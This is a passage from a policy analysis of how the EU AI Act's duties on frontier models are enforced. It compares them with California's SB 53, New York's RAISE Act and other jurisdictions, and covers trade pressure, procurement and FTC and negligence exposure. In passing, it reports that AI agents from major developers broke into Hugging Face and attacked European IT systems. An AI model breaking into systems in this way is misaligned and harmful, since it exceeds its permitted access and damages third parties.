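The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). If the upper tier contains 5 to 15 companies, as the Code's drafters expected, that is between two and seven people per company. That could be enough to read the reports carefully, but it is very few for testing several new models a year from developers with thousands of employees.

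The unit gets help from the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts whom the Commission can appoint as evaluators without an open call. The Commission has also hired Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist who works on verifying AI systems, as lead scientific adviser. Christoph nevertheless considers the office badly under-resourced, citing a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

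The office can also learn about problems from others. Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #99* notes that national authorities can ask the Commission to act and that the Scientific Panel can send it alerts. Companies that build on a model can complain through a dedicated channel, described in the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), but they may hesitate to report a supplier they depend on. A separate tool for whistleblowers could be more useful, because a developer's own staff know what its reports leave out.

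For now, the AI Office mostly has to trust what developers report. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, Pour Demain, The Future Society and CeSIA point out that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations. The signatories want the EU to be able to check claims about training compute and test results. Training compute is a good place to start, because it usually determines whether a model belongs in the upper tier.

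### What the Omnibus postponed

The AI Omnibus left the duties on general-purpose models, and the powers to enforce them, on schedule, though it is often taken as a sign that the EU is becoming less willing to regulate AI. It took effect on 27 July 2026, days before enforcement began, and delayed the rules on high-risk uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, by 16 months to two years.

The model duties took effect in August 2025 as scheduled, despite calls for a delay. In mid-2025 CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy, thought both the model duties and the high-risk rules would most likely slip by one to two years. Sweden's prime minister had called for a pause, and Czech and Spanish ministers also wanted changes to the timetable or the rules. The head of the AI Office, Lucilla Sioli, insisted that the August date for models would stand.

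Perugini treats the delay as a retreat under foreign and corporate pressure, although he accepts that public sources can't show how much that pressure mattered. The technical standards for high-risk AI were in fact late. He also describes the labelling rules for chatbots and deepfakes as what remained on 2 August, but enforcement of the model rules also began that day.

The Omnibus expanded the AI Office's job to include supervising many AI products whose provider also makes the underlying model, as well as AI built into very large platforms and search engines. This gives the office more formal authority, but the extra work could easily take staff away from frontier models.

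### Pressure from Washington

The US government has tied trade to EU digital law for some time. In November 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked tariff relief to changes in the EU's digital rules. After the Commission fined X that December, the US barred former commissioner Thierry Breton from entering the country. In April 2026, Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, blamed the Digital Markets Act for "90 percent of issues" in AI cooperation with the EU.

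The July fine on Google drew the sharpest response. The Commission fined the company €460 million for favouring its own services in search results and €430 million for restricting app developers in its Play store. The next day, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and promised an investigation under Section 301 of the Trade Act, which the United States used to impose tariffs on Chinese goods in 2018. Perugini notes that such investigations typically finish within a year, and concludes that Europe loses control over its digital markets whether it enforces its laws or postpones them.

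His account fits the Digital Markets Act better than the AI Act. A month after Trump's threat, the AI Office sent its first requests anyway, including to developers of the most advanced models, most of which are American. Asking questions carries little risk for the EU, so the requests do not prove that it would fine OpenAI. But a case about agents that broke into Hugging Face, an American company, would be harder to portray as an attack on American business than a fine over app-store rules.

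The midterm elections in November 2026 may have eased the pressure slightly. Democrats won both chambers of Congress, and voter surveys suggested that worries about AI and data centres had helped them. According to a Financial Times report cited by Uuk, the EU then renewed its push for global AI rules. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen saw a chance to discuss them with Congress, but expected this to take time.

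The new Congress does not sit until January 2027, and the president will still control Section 301 investigations. Democrats who want stricter AI rules may also prefer writing American ones to defending European fines. The elections therefore improve the prospects for cooperation more than they reduce the immediate risk of tariffs.

### Would developers leave?

Developers can threaten to keep their models out of Europe. In May 2023, while the EU was still negotiating the Act, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might stop operating there if it could not comply. Two days later he wrote that it had no plans to leave.

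The threat was weak because leaving is expensive. Suppose the developer with $50 billion in revenue earns $10 billion in the EU and keeps $4 billion after the cost of serving those customers. It would be better off staying even if it paid the maximum fine every year. Leaving would also hand its customers to Mistral or to Chinese competitors. Delaying a model or limiting its features costs much less, so it is a more believable threat, and there are several cases of it:

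| Model or product | What happened in the EU | Was the AI Act the reason? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude chatbot | Arrived in May 2024, ten months after the US and UK | Unlikely: the Act was not yet in force |
| OpenAI's video generator Sora | Arrived in February 2025, almost three months after the US | Unlikely: the UK and Switzerland also had to wait |
| Meta's Llama 4 | April 2025 licence gave no rights to EU-based users | No clear evidence: the duties on models had not begun |
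| Anthropic's two newest models, June 2026 | Unavailable for 18 days | No: a US government order |

The Sora case is useful because the AI Act does not apply in Britain or Switzerland. Both have privacy laws similar to the EU's, and such laws had already delayed other AI products. Companies may also have been cautious about AI Act duties still to come, so these dates do not rule out some indirect influence from the Act.

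Since the duties began in August 2025, no developer is known to have withheld a frontier model from the EU because of them. OpenAI launched GPT-5 in Europe and the United States on the same day, less than a week after the duties took effect. Companies rarely fully explain delays, so outsiders may have missed some cases. But the late training summaries suggest that developers had an easier option than withholding their models, which was to sell them in Europe and do the paperwork later. Stricter enforcement would remove that option, and until then it will be unclear whether developers prefer to comply or to launch late.

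### The June export-control order

The US government caused the most serious interruption to Europe's access. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from its two newest models. Anthropic could not tell foreign nationals from American citizens, so it blocked public access worldwide. The department lifted the order on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed new cybersecurity safeguards and testing arrangements with federal agencies.

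This was the first time the US government had used export controls on access to AI models rather than on chips or other hardware. It also shows that splitting a market by citizenship is harder than splitting it by location, because a developer can usually tell whether a customer is in France but may not know whether a customer in Ohio is a French citizen. The order is therefore weak evidence of whether Anthropic could withdraw from the EU alone, which would be technically much easier.

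The Commission's power to order a model withdrawn is less frightening to developers than it looks in the Act, because they know European businesses and governments have few good substitutes. Three American companies hold about 70% of the European cloud market, and Mistral is much smaller than its American rivals. If the Commission ordered OpenAI to withdraw its best model, European hospitals, banks and software companies would lose it while their competitors elsewhere kept it.

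The order could make European politicians more or less willing to enforce the Act. Some will be reluctant to put access at further risk, while others will conclude that restraint offers little protection, since Washington can cut Europe off for reasons unrelated to EU law. The order also got American officials new safeguards in 18 days, and the AI Office has not yet publicly matched that result with its own powers.

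### How far to push

The policy researcher Anton Leicht argues that enforcement against frontier developers is politically fragile, and the events of 2026 give his argument a good deal of support. If a fine on OpenAI led to tariffs, German carmakers and French winemakers would pay for them while getting no obvious benefit from better tests of a Californian model. They would quickly complain to their governments. A developer that expects Brussels to back down has less reason to comply.

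Those who want full enforcement reply that holding back has drawbacks too. The open letter, whose supporters include two members of the European Parliament and the AI researcher Stuart Russell, urges EU leaders to follow the information requests with whatever further steps prove necessary, up to fines and removal from the market. It cites attacks by AI systems on European IT systems during 2026 and argues that enforcement would benefit European companies. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through Parliament, has also called on the AI Office to use its powers more actively. Christoph adds that the office's first months will influence how much companies invest in compliance for years to come.

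Leicht's point applies more strongly to large fines and recalls, which do visible harm and are easy for Washington to attack, than to evaluations. Testing a model takes nothing away from European customers, and a regulator that found a serious flaw would have a much better public case for going further. The AI Office could start with evaluations before trade tensions ease, although it would need more than 36 people to do them regularly.

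The Act also allows a case to be settled without a fine. During a formal dialogue, a developer can offer commitments to reduce a systemic risk, and the Commission can make them legally binding. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where companies often promise to change their behaviour to end an investigation. Such a deal would help people outside Europe most if it changed the shared model itself.

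## Other governments: imitation, rival rules and gaps

Governments outside the EU could make its rules a global baseline by writing similar duties into their own laws. American law matters most because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI are based in the US, so it applies to them whether or not they sell a particular model in Europe. Congress has not passed a law on frontier models, so for now the American rules come from California and New York.

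### What California and New York require

California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. A company is a frontier developer if it trains a model using more than 10^26 operations, and a large frontier developer if it also has more than $500 million in annual revenue (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025). Most of the duties fall on large developers.

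A large developer must write a framework for managing catastrophic risk, publish it on its website and follow it. Its topics include how the company decides that a model has become dangerous, what it does then, and whether it uses outside evaluators. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025) also lists the security of unreleased model weights and the risks of internal use.

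The law lets each company decide what goes in its framework. Committee staff in the California State Assembly noted that the bill sets no particular standards and only requires developers to explain "whether and how" they assess and manage these risks. A company that tests very little can therefore comply by disclosing that. But if it commits to a test in its framework and then skips it, it has broken state law.

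Developers must also publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model. A large developer's report summarises its risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, companies that meet only the compute threshold publish a shorter version. Developers may redact trade secrets and security details, but *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, as published by Public.Law, requires them to describe and justify each kind of redaction and keep the unredacted text for five years.

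Some information goes only to the state. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis of the bill, explains that large developers send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The law also bars developers from silencing or punishing employees with safety responsibilities who alert the authorities to a serious danger. Large developers must give these employees an anonymous way to raise concerns internally. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

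The version of New York's RAISE Act passed by the legislature in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines up to $30 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that replaced most of this with California's approach. From January 2027, large developers will have to publish frameworks and transparency reports much like California's, and the maximum fine will be $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. New York left out special protection for whistleblowers, but its new office in the Department of Financial Services can write further rules, so the law could become more demanding without another vote.

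### California and the EU, duty by duty

| Subject | EU: AI Act and Code of Practice | California: SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^25 operations, whatever the company's revenue | Over 10^26 operations; most duties only above $500 million in revenue |
| Company framework | Full text to the AI Office; public summary where necessary | Published, with redactions |
| Report on each model | To the AI Office; public summary where necessary | Published at release |
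| Tests | Compulsory, covering at least four risks | None prescribed, but the company must follow its own framework |
| Outside evaluators | Required, with exceptions | Company discloses how far it used them |
| Unacceptable risk | Company must not proceed | Company explains how it decides |
| Internal use | Mostly for models that later reach the EU market | Covered, with regular summaries to the state |
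| Whistleblowers | EU whistleblower law, plus a promise in the Code not to retaliate | Protection in SB 53 itself |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation |

California is stricter about publication and internal use, but the EU is stricter about nearly everything that determines how well a company tests its models. The EU's penalties can also be much larger. Its maximum fine for a developer with $50 billion in revenue would equal the combined fines for 1,500 violations in California, each penalized at the highest rate.

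The difference in compute thresholds matters more for smaller developers than for the largest American ones, whose best models probably exceed both. Schwab and colleagues note that estimates put France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere below 10^26 operations. Such companies can fall into the EU's upper tier and still have no obligations under California's SB 53.

### Did California copy the EU?

The record of California's bill points to American origins, although its rules resemble the EU's. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, credited a group of experts whom Governor Gavin Newsom appointed after vetoing Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047, in 2024. Wiener's statement in the California Senate Rules Committee analysis does not mention the EU. The bill's sponsors traced each of its main parts (published safety protocols, transparency reports, incident reporting and whistleblower protection) to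 a recommendation in the experts' June 2025 report. They also pointed to Stanford's transparency index and developers' voluntary commitments. The law's findings, in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025), also cite the experts' report.

California's rules and the EU's probably resemble each other mostly because both drew on the same company policies and the same circle of researchers. The figure of 10^26 operations comes from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, and SB 1047 used it as well. That bill already called for safety protocols when Wiener introduced it in February 2024, months before drafting of the EU's Code began.

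In August 2025 OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, wrote to Governor Newsom suggesting that California treat developers that had signed the EU's Code as complying with the state's own rules. SB 53 contains no such provision. It lets the state accept an equivalent federal rule on incident reporting in place of its own, but not a European one.

EU practice could still influence compliance in California through the state law's references to standards. *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) describes a requirement that developers explain how their frameworks incorporate national and international standards and industry best practice. From 2027, the state's technology department must also consider international standards when it advises on which companies the law should cover. The Code is not a formal international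 standard, but a developer could cite it as best practice.

California has had more obvious success in exporting its rules. When Governor Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act, she said it built on California's framework, which makes it the clearest case so far of one government copying another's frontier AI rules. Governor Newsom had hoped for this, and Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* quotes his ambition to shape AI policy "beyond our borders".

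### Could Washington sweep the state laws away?

Congress can pre-empt state laws, which means displacing them with a federal law on the same subject. Republicans have tried several times to pre-empt state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on such laws from a budget bill. By November, House Republicans were promoting a new version of the ban (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*).

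President Trump then signed an executive order in December 2025 directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. A president cannot cancel a state law by order, so headlines saying he had blocked these laws were wrong, as Techdirt's *Trump Pretends To Block State AI Laws; Media Pretends That's Legal* (2025) pointed out. A lawsuit could still succeed, and the threat of one may make other states more cautious.

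The most serious proposal, a June 2026 draft bill from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would preempt state laws on AI development for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). It would therefore probably suspend much of SB 53 and the RAISE Act. In exchange, frontier developers would face audits twice a year. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that House Democrats rejected it within hours.

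In early December 2026, the state laws still stood. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that EPIC has fought every federal attempt to pre-empt them over the past year. Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive, although a federal standard is possible.

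Federal pre-emption of state rules could still leave developers with equal or stricter duties. Compulsory audits would demand more than anything in SB 53 and could come close to the EU's evaluation duty, depending on what the auditors examined. The worst outcome for people outside Europe would be a federal law that suspended the state rules without replacing them. The EU would then be the only one of these governments with binding safety duties on American developers.

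### Why California may be the real baseline

A developer can avoid the AI Act by keeping a model off the European market, but it can't easily avoid the law of the state where it has its offices, researchers and much of its business. SB 53 also applies to companies that refused to sign the EU's Code, such as Meta, which still has to publish a framework in California and follow it. Schwab and colleagues point out that the AI Omnibus deleted the Commission's power to give such codes general validity, so the EU can no longer make the Code binding on companies that didn't sign it.

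California's other advantage is that its frameworks are public. The AI Office receives fuller documents, but a hospital in São Paulo can read OpenAI's Californian framework today to learn how the company handles biological risk. California also forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A company that exaggerates its safety testing to a global audience can therefore face a penalty in California, although the hospital cannot sue under SB 53.

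This baseline is broad but rather shallow. In California, a company writes its own promises and can weaken them later if it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. A $1 million fine is trivial for a company that would earn far more by launching a month earlier. California also doesn't require any developer to test for manipulation.

### Twenty jurisdictions without a frontier developer

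The best evidence on the rest of the world comes from the study by Schwab and colleagues, published in August 2026. They chose jurisdictions that host no frontier developer but have some influence over how people use AI. The twenty are:

- the EU, with France and Germany also counted separately
- the UK, Switzerland, Canada and Australia
- Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore and India
- Israel and the United Arab Emirates
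- Brazil, Chile and Peru
- Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa

The researchers read laws, official guidance, strategies and bills published by 30 July 2026. They looked for rules in four areas: assessment of systemic risk, evaluation and verification, prohibitions and the detection of breaches, and serious incident reporting. A document counted only if it defined general-purpose AI or a recognised type of it, such as generative AI, or addressed risks specific to such models. For each rule, they recorded whom it bound, how strongly and with what consequence. If a completed search of a country's documents found no rules in an area, they recorded that as a finding.

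A study of twenty jurisdictions found 382 rules in 101 documents, but only 85, or 22%, were in binding law. The EU had 26 of these and Brazil 18. Ten jurisdictions had no binding rules of their own. The UK had 12, all in laws on online safety and crime, and none placed a duty on the company that builds a general-purpose model.

The gap between activity and obligation is clearest in evaluation. Of the 136 rules on evaluation and verification that the researchers counted, six were binding, and only four of those required anyone to carry out or undergo a check. Across all 136, companies and agencies mostly check their own work. Eleven jurisdictions have a public body that evaluates AI, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, but only the EU's can act on what it finds.

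The headline finding is that no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on model developers. However, the detailed results list Article 30 of South Korea's AI law as such a duty. Article 30 only requires companies to make an effort to have high-impact AI checked or certified in advance. If a duty to try does not count as a duty to evaluate, the headline finding is correct. It would be safer to say that no other jurisdiction in the sample clearly forces developers to test their models.

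None of these jurisdictions outside the EU has a binding rule in force that requires model providers to report serious AI incidents. India's binding rule covers online intermediaries, and one in Brazil covers the courts' own use of AI.

The study's framework draws partly on the AI Act, so the EU was always likely to score well. The study records what documents require, not what companies do. The researchers used an AI model to help extract about four fifths of the records, although a person checked every one against the original text.

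### South Korea, Japan, Brazil and China

South Korea has come closest to the EU's approach. Its AI law took effect in January 2026 and requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life. These duties apply only to models that are trained with more than 10^26 operations, use state-of-the-art technology and have a potentially severe impact. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would therefore normally be in the EU's upper tier but not in Korea's.

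Korea's penalties are also much smaller than the EU's. CEPA puts the maximum fine at 30 million won, or about €21,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. Korea seems to have borrowed the idea of regulating models by their capabilities without the large fines that make companies take such rules seriously.

Japan imposes no binding duties on model developers, and its 2025 AI law sets out principles without penalties for them. The government does use its power as a customer, though. Under a 2026 guideline, its suppliers of generative AI have to meet testing requirements, and officials check a system before release and again after a major model update. A Japanese expert told Schwab and colleagues that companies take a ministry's guidance to mean "obey". Japan may therefore get more compliance than its laws alone would produce, although a developer in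 San Francisco is less likely than one in Tokyo to treat guidance as an order.

A Brazilian bill would bring the country much closer to the EU by requiring providers to assess systemic risks, evaluate their systems and report serious incidents. The Senate approved it in December 2024, but it was still in committee in the lower house in July 2026, more than three years after its introduction. Brazil already has binding rules on AI in courts, elections and crime, but their risk-assessment and evaluation duties fall on courts and on people who distribute synthetic campaign material, not on model developers. Until the bill passes, Brazilian users of OpenAI's models depend on the measures the company takes for Europe or California.

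China, the other home of frontier developers, has a system largely independent of the EU's. It has no general AI law, but it has regulated generative AI services since August 2023, a year before the AI Act entered into force. Before offering the public a service that could influence public opinion, a company must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the internet regulator. China's technical requirements are more specific than the Code's and include pass marks that the EU leaves to companies. A company must have a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and its model must refuse at least 95% of a separate set of questions that it should refuse.

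The Chinese tests mainly concern content, including politically forbidden content. China's guidance on loss of control and weapons is voluntary, and its binding rules don't cover models that a company offers only abroad. Some Chinese content controls still reach users in other countries. DeepSeek's open models often avoided questions about the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre even when people abroad ran them on their own computers, because the company had trained the refusals into the weights. This is good evidence that safeguards in a shared model spread regardless of which government wanted them, including to users who may not want them.

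### Why so few governments have copied the Act

Anda Bologa of CEPA argued in 2025 that the Act was inspiring few other governments. She found that only Canada and Brazil were drafting similar frameworks, while Peru had passed laws that echoed the EU's but lacked the means to enforce them. Britain, Japan, Singapore, Australia and Switzerland had chosen lighter approaches. Norway is adopting the Act, but as a member of the European Economic Area it is expected to take on EU market rules.

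The case for imitation has weakened since then. Canada's bill had already lapsed in January 2025, and a Canadian expert told Schwab and colleagues not to expect a general AI law. The Chilean government's bill followed the AI Act closely, but academics, companies and civil society groups opposed it at public hearings. The administration that took office in March 2026 has not supported it.

Bologa offers several explanations. The Act is hard to copy because it combines product-safety audits, tests of fundamental rights and voluntary codes in one law. The EU also moved before international bodies had agreed on an approach, and its rules impose large costs before a product reaches the market. These explanations apply mostly to the Act's rules on uses of AI, where a start-up may have to pay for an assessment before it has any customers. They apply less to the duties on frontier models, which fall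 on a few very rich companies.

Other countries have shown more interest in the Act's category of high-risk uses, which Bologa criticises, than in its category of general-purpose models. Schwab and colleagues found that the high-risk category had spread, while no other jurisdiction in their sample had adopted the general-purpose category by name. Governments tend to regulate organisations they already supervise, such as banks, hospitals and online platforms. A government with no frontier developer on its territory has little practical power over how one trains a model. It may also reasonably expect to benefit from European tests of the same model without paying for a regulator.

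A serious accident could change this, as Bologa also suggested. The break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models became public only days before the twenty-jurisdiction study stopped collecting documents, too late for it to capture any response. A repeat of the study in 2027 would show whether the break-ins led other governments to write duties for developers.

### Do EU-style rules suit poorer countries?

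The strongest critics think poorer countries should not want the EU's rules at all. Ayesha Bhatti of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank affiliated with ITIF, calls the Brussels effect "regulatory imperialism". In *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* (2026), she argues that countries copy EU law to protect their trade with Europe, although they had no say in writing it and cannot afford to enforce it. Her best example is Kenya. The EU supported Kenya's 2019 data protection law and promoted it as a model, but by January 2026 the EU had still not formally recognised the law as adequate, a step that would let personal data move freely from Europe to Kenya.

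Bhatti's economic evidence is less convincing. She cites a study in which growing restrictions on data reduced South Africa's output by 9.1% between 2013 and 2018. But the GDPR took effect only in May 2018, so it can hardly explain most of that loss. Her evidence also concerns privacy law, which affects almost every business that holds customer data. By contrast, a Kenyan version of Article 55 would apply to OpenAI and Google, but a Nairobi start-up that only used their models would not have to run the tests.

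The objection about enforcement is much stronger. The AI Office has 36 people in its evaluation unit and already struggles to check what developers report. A new regulator in a poorer country would probably have fewer staff, and a large developer might ignore the regulator or withdraw its product. An unenforceable law could be worse than no law if it leads people to believe that someone has tested the models they use.

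Governments that copy the EU's rules could also adopt its priorities. In *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, Okolo and Raji (2026) review criticism that European rules fit other societies' norms and economies poorly. They contrast the AI Act with the African Union's 2024 strategy, which gives more attention to electronic waste, pressure on water supplies and the loss of African knowledge and cultural identity. None of these is among the four risks that the Code requires providers to assess. A model could pass every test the Code requires and still give dangerously bad medical advice in Swahili.

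Kenya and Nigeria have nevertheless drafted bills with some of the most demanding duties on providers in the twenty-jurisdiction sample, though neither country had enacted them by July 2026. Apart from any European pressure, both countries have their own reason to want strict rules, because they will rely on models that they did not build and cannot inspect.

Cooperation may suit such countries better than copying the whole Act. M. V. Iradukunda, who expects the Code to become a global baseline for its signatories, proposes that these countries keep databases of serious incidents, organised by the Code's categories of harm, and share them with the AI Office, which can order changes to a model. According to Schwab and colleagues, Iradukunda also warns that the better-resourced partner would set the agenda. Despite that drawback, Kenya would achieve more by reporting an incident if this led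 the AI Office to have a shared model fixed than by issuing a fine that the developer never paid.

### A common minimum

A large developer that did only what the EU and California both require would write a framework covering weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, with defined levels of dangerous capability and safeguards for each. It would explain how it protected its model weights and who was responsible for risk. With each new frontier model, it would report on the risks it had assessed and any outside testing. It would publish a summary of its training data, which another Californian law also requires. It would report an accident in which it lost control of a model and someone died. It could not punish a safety researcher who warned the authorities.

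Much of the common minimum was already in the voluntary policies developers wrote before either law applied. It is valuable because one government can no longer remove it alone. If Congress suspended SB 53, the EU's duties would remain, and if the EU weakened the Code under trade pressure, California would still require a framework from American developers. South Korea could join with fairly small changes to its law, mainly adding a duty to publish and a much larger fine.

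Only the EU would add the following:

- state-of-the-art tests, whatever the company's own framework promises
- assessment of manipulation and of risks to fundamental rights
- outside evaluation, with limited exceptions
- a duty not to proceed when the risk is unacceptable
- a regulator that can demand the weights and test the model itself
- reports of serious break-ins that injure nobody

The tests and the duty not to proceed are the most valuable additions for people in other countries, because both can change a shared model before anyone uses it. The regulator's access helps them only indirectly.

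Brazil or Kenya could draw on both systems without writing a long law. Either government could require developers that sell to its public services to supply the framework they publish for California and a redacted copy of the Model Report they give the AI Office. Providing the framework would take no extra work. Providing the Model Report would take some legal work and reveal facts that most companies prefer to keep private, so the developers' responses would show how far they were willing to extend EU practice for a foreign customer.

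## Why firms under looser law might still follow stricter norms

A government can get safety documents without an AI law by making them a condition of its contracts. Private customers can do the same, and consumer-protection agencies, courts, investors and insurers can apply less direct pressure for documentation. These pressures matter most for a developer whose home law requires little, though some of the same institutions also give that developer good reasons to write down as little as possible.

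### Customers with European duties

Suppose an American company uses another company's model to build software that ranks job applicants, and sells it in Munich and Cleveland. Recruitment is a high-risk use under the AI Act, so from December 2027 the company will need technical documentation for its product. It can't write that without knowing how the underlying model behaves. In the process described in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026), the software company gets a model card or technical dossier from the model's developer, uses it to assess its own risks, and then documents the finished system. The employer in Munich has to follow the instructions that come with the software and keep its logs for at least six months.

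If a software company sells the same product in Munich and Cleveland, the documentation for its Munich customers covers its American customers too. Its engineers have also learned what to ask a model supplier for. If a cheaper model came with no description of its weaknesses, they would have to test it themselves or give up the Munich business.

One large customer can be enough to make a developer follow stricter norms than local law requires. In the invented example of a risk report, the developer would supply the report outside Europe only if the benefit exceeded €1.9 million. If a Brazilian bank made the report a condition of a €10 million contract with a 20% margin, that would add €2 million to the benefit.

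Anthropic's sales suggest that business customers have this kind of influence. Less than 20% of its 2025 revenue came from subscriptions, and about 47% of its sales came through partners such as Amazon and Google, according to Eastmoney's *Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场* (2026). Amazon and Google sell to companies in many countries and have both signed the Code for their own models. They would probably rather keep one set of documents for each model than a separate set for each country, though this is a guess based on how they do business.

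Customers also like certificates. Anthropic says it meets ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, and presents this as independent validation of its risk frameworks. No general American law requires the certificate, so this is a case of a developer keeping auditable records for other reasons. But the standard covers how a company organises its work, so an auditor can approve the procedures without finding out whether the model would help someone make a virus.

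Customer demand leaves much the same gap. A recruitment company, for example, wants to know about a model's accuracy, bias, supported languages and data handling. It has no use for a biological weapons evaluation, and Annex XII does not entitle it to one. Demand from business customers is therefore likely to spread the ordinary part of EU documentation but do little to spread the tests that matter most to the public.

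### Governments as customers

Christoph counts procurement budgets among the EU's sources of influence. The American government also buys a lot of software, and since December 2025 federal agencies have been under White House guidance to ask language model suppliers for documents such as model cards and acceptable-use policies. A developer that has prepared these documents for a federal agency can also give them to a hospital in Lyon at no extra cost, though they contain much less than a Model Report.

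A government can also use its purchases to push for looser practice. Anthropic refused to let the US government use its models for every lawful purpose, because that would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026, President Trump announced a government-wide ban on Anthropic's models, and the Department of War designated the company a national security risk (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August. A divided appeals panel upheld the designation in September, and Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

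The dispute was about permitted uses, so it provides little direct evidence about documentation. Still, every developer could see that a very large customer might punish a company for setting terms stricter than the law required. Nolan adds that Anthropic expects some private customers to delay purchases or ask for extra contractual protection because of the dispute.

### Promises that the Federal Trade Commission can enforce

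The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. Roughly, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that affects her decisions. This law doesn't require a developer to publish a testing policy, but if the developer publishes one and ignores it, the FTC can treat the policy as a deceptive claim.

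A close precedent began in 2000, when American companies could first publicly certify that they followed privacy principles agreed with the EU. Joining was voluntary, but the FTC brought dozens of cases against companies that falsely claimed to take part. A developer that told all its users it followed the Code of Practice would run a similar risk if it did not, though it could avoid most of that risk by limiting the claim to the EU.

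The FTC is investigating Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that the investigation began in the summer of 2026 and that an agency spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas. Curi (2026), in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, reports that each demand is more than 50 pages long. The FTC wants documents on security incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, along with marketing materials, which it would need to compare the companies' public claims with their internal files.

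On 26 October the agency went further and demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and people at other AI companies (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). The demands seek evidence and do not accuse anyone of wrongdoing. A group of state attorneys general, however, sued OpenAI on 14 October, alleging that it misled users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot.

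The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim. Instead, it obtains an order, which often lasts twenty years, and can seek penalties if the company violates it. Facebook's 2019 settlement reached $5 billion partly because the company was already under a 2012 order. An order against a frontier developer could require detailed records and regular outside audits, and these requirements might well cover every user of a shared model. Anthropic has told investors that the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to its models' design.

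But the FTC would be enforcing the company's own promises, so the standard would be weaker than the Code if those promises are. Politics also makes this pressure unreliable. The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, co-chairs President Trump's task force on AI, and in Curi's reading, the focus on Anthropic appears to confirm the company's warning that it would face disproportionate scrutiny. A later administration could drop the matter or target another company.

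### Negligence suits

A person who sues for negligence must show that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the harm. American courts treat an industry's usual practice as evidence of reasonable care, but they can still find the whole industry careless. In the best-known case, *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats lost their coal barges in a storm off New Jersey. Radio receivers would have given the crews the weather forecast. Most tug owners did not supply radios, but the court still held the owner liable because radios were cheap and would have prevented the loss.

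Learned Hand, the judge who wrote that opinion, later turned the reasoning into a formula. A company is careless if it skips a precaution that costs less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. For instance, a $1 million test that cuts the chance of a $500 million accident by one percentage point is worth $5 million, so skipping it looks negligent.

The AI Act does not bind an American company's conduct in Ohio, but a lawyer there could tell a jury that most competitors run a test because the Code requires it. The company's own European practice would be even stronger evidence. If a developer ran a safety filter in France but switched it off in Ohio, a victim could show that the developer knew about the danger, already had the precaution and could have left it on at little cost. Developers can easily vary safeguards by region, but that ease also makes switching one off harder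 to defend in court, which gives them some reason to leave it on.

So far the evidence for this pressure comes mostly from legal complaints. In August 2025, the parents of a sixteen-year-old who died by suicide sued OpenAI in California, alleging among other things that it had compressed months of planned safety testing for GPT-4o into a week to beat a competitor to market. The allegation is not proof of what OpenAI did, but it shows that lawyers look at testing schedules. A developer expecting such suits would want records showing that it tested properly.

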